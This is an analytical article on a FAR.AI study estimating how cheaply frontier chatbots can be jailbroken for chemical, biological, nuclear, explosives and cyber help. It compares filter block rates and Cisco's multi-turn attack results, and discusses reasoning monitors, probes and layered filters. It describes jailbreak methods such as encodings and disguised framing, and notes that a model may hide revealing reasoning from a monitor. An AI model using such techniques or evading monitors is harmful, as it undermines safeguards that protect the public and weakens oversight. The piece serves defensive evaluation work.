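The $14,200 bound comes from a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. Let p be the share of all combinations that are universal jailbreaks. The chance that 1,000 random attacks include none of them is (1 − p)^1,000. Setting this to 5% gives:

(1 − p)^1,000 = 0.05

p ≈ 3 / 1,000

The researchers can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 3 combinations in 1,000 work. An attacker who picked combinations at random would have to test at least 333 on average to find one that works. The $14,200 bound is 333 times the cost of testing one combination, which is about $43.

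That cost per combination looks too high. Timm and colleagues report the same bound for an attacker who tests every combination on 103 requests and for one who first tests each on eight requests and drops those that fail. If nearly every combination failed the first check, the second attacker's search would be about 13 times cheaper by their formula, lowering the bound to roughly $1,100. This is still more than any of the careful estimates for Grok and Gemini, so the ranking holds. But the headline claim of a more than hundredfold gap depends on the higher bound.

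A share of 3 in 1,000 would also mean that about 300,000 of 100 million combinations work. The 500 expert-guided attacks are better evidence that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are robust, because the same attacks were so successful against the other two models. Neither search provides evidence about techniques outside the 67. Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable 5's original cyber filter only a month earlier.

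### Encodings compared with changes of framing

The researchers also estimated each technique's contribution by subtracting the success rate of random attacks without it from the rate of those with it. The five techniques that the tester favoured most relative to random selection all raised the success rate. Five that the tester left out had almost no effect or lowered it. Some techniques raised the success rate on both Grok and Gemini in every domain, while others raised it in some domains and lowered it in others.

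The published chart labels the techniques with numbers instead of names to avoid helping attackers, so readers can't tell from it whether encodings and pictures of text work better or worse than changes of framing such as personas. FAR.AI offers an unredacted version to governments, developers and established security researchers.

An average for encodings would be hard to interpret because Base64 could get more requests past a filter but also cause more misunderstandings, and these effects could cancel out.

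### Where requests were blocked before the model replied

Timm and colleagues also recorded how many of the plain requests each company's system rejected before the model wrote anything. Fable 5's system rejected all of them. The table averages the results for the two kinds of request and adds the careful cost estimates.

| Domain | Grok 4.5, blocked | Grok 4.5, cost of a jailbreak | Gemini 3.1 Pro, blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro, cost of a jailbreak | GPT-5.6 Sol, blocked |
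|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 39% | $102 | 1% | $307 | 1% |
| Biological | 82% | None found | 99% | None found | 90% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | $136 | 0% | $393 | 11% |
| Explosives | 0% | $164 | 0% | $316 | 8% |
| Cyber | 0% | $206 | 0% | $581 | 88% |

SpaceXAI and Google evidently aim their input filters mainly at biology, the only domain where the random search found no universal jailbreak for either model. This result is the study's best evidence that filters add protection, although the judge's high miss rate in biology probably contributed to it too.

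Grok's system rejected 39% of the plain chemical requests, yet chemistry was its cheapest domain to jailbreak. GPT-5.6 Sol's system rejected almost none of them in advance and still withstood every attack, so something else must have stopped the attacks, possibly refusal training or a filter on the reply. FAR.AI tested each model and its filters as one system, so its results can't show which it was.

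### What the other layers can read

FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), credits the success of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to several independent layers of protection. This is plausible, but FAR.AI did not test it by switching layers off. The technical report says more cautiously that the strongest safeguards appear to result from more than a year of repeated testing and repair. Outside testers were part of that work. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies describes how his team at UK AISI found attacks on ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5 and Anthropic's classifiers and helped the companies fix them.

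Timm and colleagues recommend separate filters for prompts and replies. They say the filters should decode common encodings, extract text from images and check earlier turns. Because disguised or indirect wording can still get past these filters, the researchers also recommend safeguards that check something other than the conversation.

One of these is a monitor for the model's reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the company can read it even when users can't. With the shortbread recipe disguised as an itinerary, the reasoning might include a note that Oslo means flour. A user can ask for the answer in code, but the company doesn't have to train the model to follow such instructions in its reasoning. The monitor can then read plain text even if the reply is encoded.

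However, a model may omit the revealing step from its written reasoning, particularly if its developer trained it to avoid triggering the monitor. A false story that misleads the model could also mislead the monitor, since both read the same explanation.

An activation probe doesn't need the model's written reasoning, so it may detect a harmful subject that the prompt, the reasoning and the reply never mention. The researchers also recommend training models to put the company's instructions above the user's, so that a user can't simply declare the safety rules suspended.

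### When two filters miss the same requests

Suppose a company runs two filters that each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their errors are independent, the second filter misses 10% of the requests that got past the first, so only 1% get past both. If they miss exactly the same requests, 10% still get past and the second filter adds nothing. The general rule is:

share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

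If the second filter missed half of the requests that got past the first, the combined miss rate would be 5%.

Filters trained on similar examples tend to make similar mistakes. Neither Llama Guard 3 nor WildGuard blocked any of the 100 Base64 requests in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, so running the two together wouldn't have blocked any either. Adding a decoder would help far more than adding a third guard of the same kind.

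Attackers also make layers less independent than they look in ordinary tests, because they keep trying until they find an attack that gets past every layer. A company that multiplied the layers' miss rates on simple attacks would therefore overestimate its protection.

Independent errors also cause more harmless requests to be blocked. If each of two filters wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests and either one can block, together they block almost 2% when their errors are independent but only 1% when they flag the same requests. Combining the filters' scores before deciding whether to block, as Anthropic does with its probe and classifier, can limit these extra false alarms.

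### Enforcement against accounts

FAR.AI's cost estimates leave out the chance that a company notices an attacker searching for a jailbreak and closes the account. On Gemini, about one random attack in 56 was universal in any domain, so an attacker who tried each on eight harmful requests would send more than 400 requests on average before finding one. If the company suspended accounts after 20 refused or blocked requests, the attacker would need perhaps 20 accounts.

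Anthropic's 30-day retention of Fable 5 traffic makes this kind of check possible. Enforcement works best against people who are still searching for a jailbreak. Once someone publishes one, others can use it from new accounts with few failed attempts. Attackers can also spread their requests over stolen accounts. A company that acts too quickly will suspend security researchers and people whose work involves sensitive questions.

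Account enforcement can still make up for a mediocre filter. If a filter catches only half of harmful requests and its errors are independent, it has about a one-in-a-million chance of missing all 20 harmful requests from one account. As with the layers, that chance is much higher if the requests share a disguise that the filter can't read.

### Attacks that adapt to the model

Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adapt to the target's replies because running them at this scale would have been too expensive. This ruled out UK AISI's Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which had already succeeded against Anthropic's deployed classifiers. The follow-up messages were also fixed, whereas a person can read a refusal and try something else.

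Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes tests in which the network equipment company Cisco tried about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks on 15 commercial models.

| Model | Success with single prompts | Success over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models | Low single digits | 11% to 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | Low single digits | Nearly 25% |
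| Gemini 3 Pro | About 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | Not given | 88% |

Turning on Grok's reasoning roughly halved the 88% attack success rate against it. These figures don't contradict FAR.AI's zeros, because the models were older than those FAR.AI tested and the two studies measured different things. They show that a model with a low attack success rate for fixed prompts can have a much higher one when attackers adapt. Models can also rank differently on the two kinds of attack. Single prompts succeeded relatively often against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, but attacks over several turns succeeded only about 8% of the time, the lowest rate for any model in the study.

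### Severity and later measurements

Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment research on advanced AI at Google DeepMind, replied that FAR.AI's results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini, because jailbreaks differ in severity. This is a fair criticism of the count, because FAR.AI's judge checked that answers were specific and relevant, but nobody checked whether they were correct or would have helped an attacker.

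The researchers respond, citing Zhu and colleagues, that companies can't rely on jailbreaks to degrade a newer model's answers. Severity would also have to differ enormously to reverse a comparison between hundreds of jailbreaks and none.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, has since published a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks. As described in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, its four criteria are nearly the same as those in the scale Anthropic drafted with its Glasswing partners. FAR.AI's prices roughly measure only one of the four criteria, how easy a jailbreak is to discover.

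Under either scale, a jailbreak of a well-protected model could get a low rating because Grok already gives the same help. That would be a poor reason for that model's developer to relax its safeguards.

FAR.AI also turned its test into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a company must use defences already common in the industry, so that no known or easily found combination of attack techniques reliably gets harmful help. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 do not meet the standard. FAR.AI says that a model that does may still be insecure. Companies will probably train against the listed techniques, so passing will be weaker evidence of security unless FAR.AI keeps adding new ones.

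In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched another public comparison, the Frontier Hazard Tracker, with 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure. Google's newer Gemini 4 Argon did best on a separate test of prompt injection, where attackers succeeded against it 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts. So Gemini 3.1 Pro's poor result in July is weak evidence about how Google's later models handle other kinds of attack.
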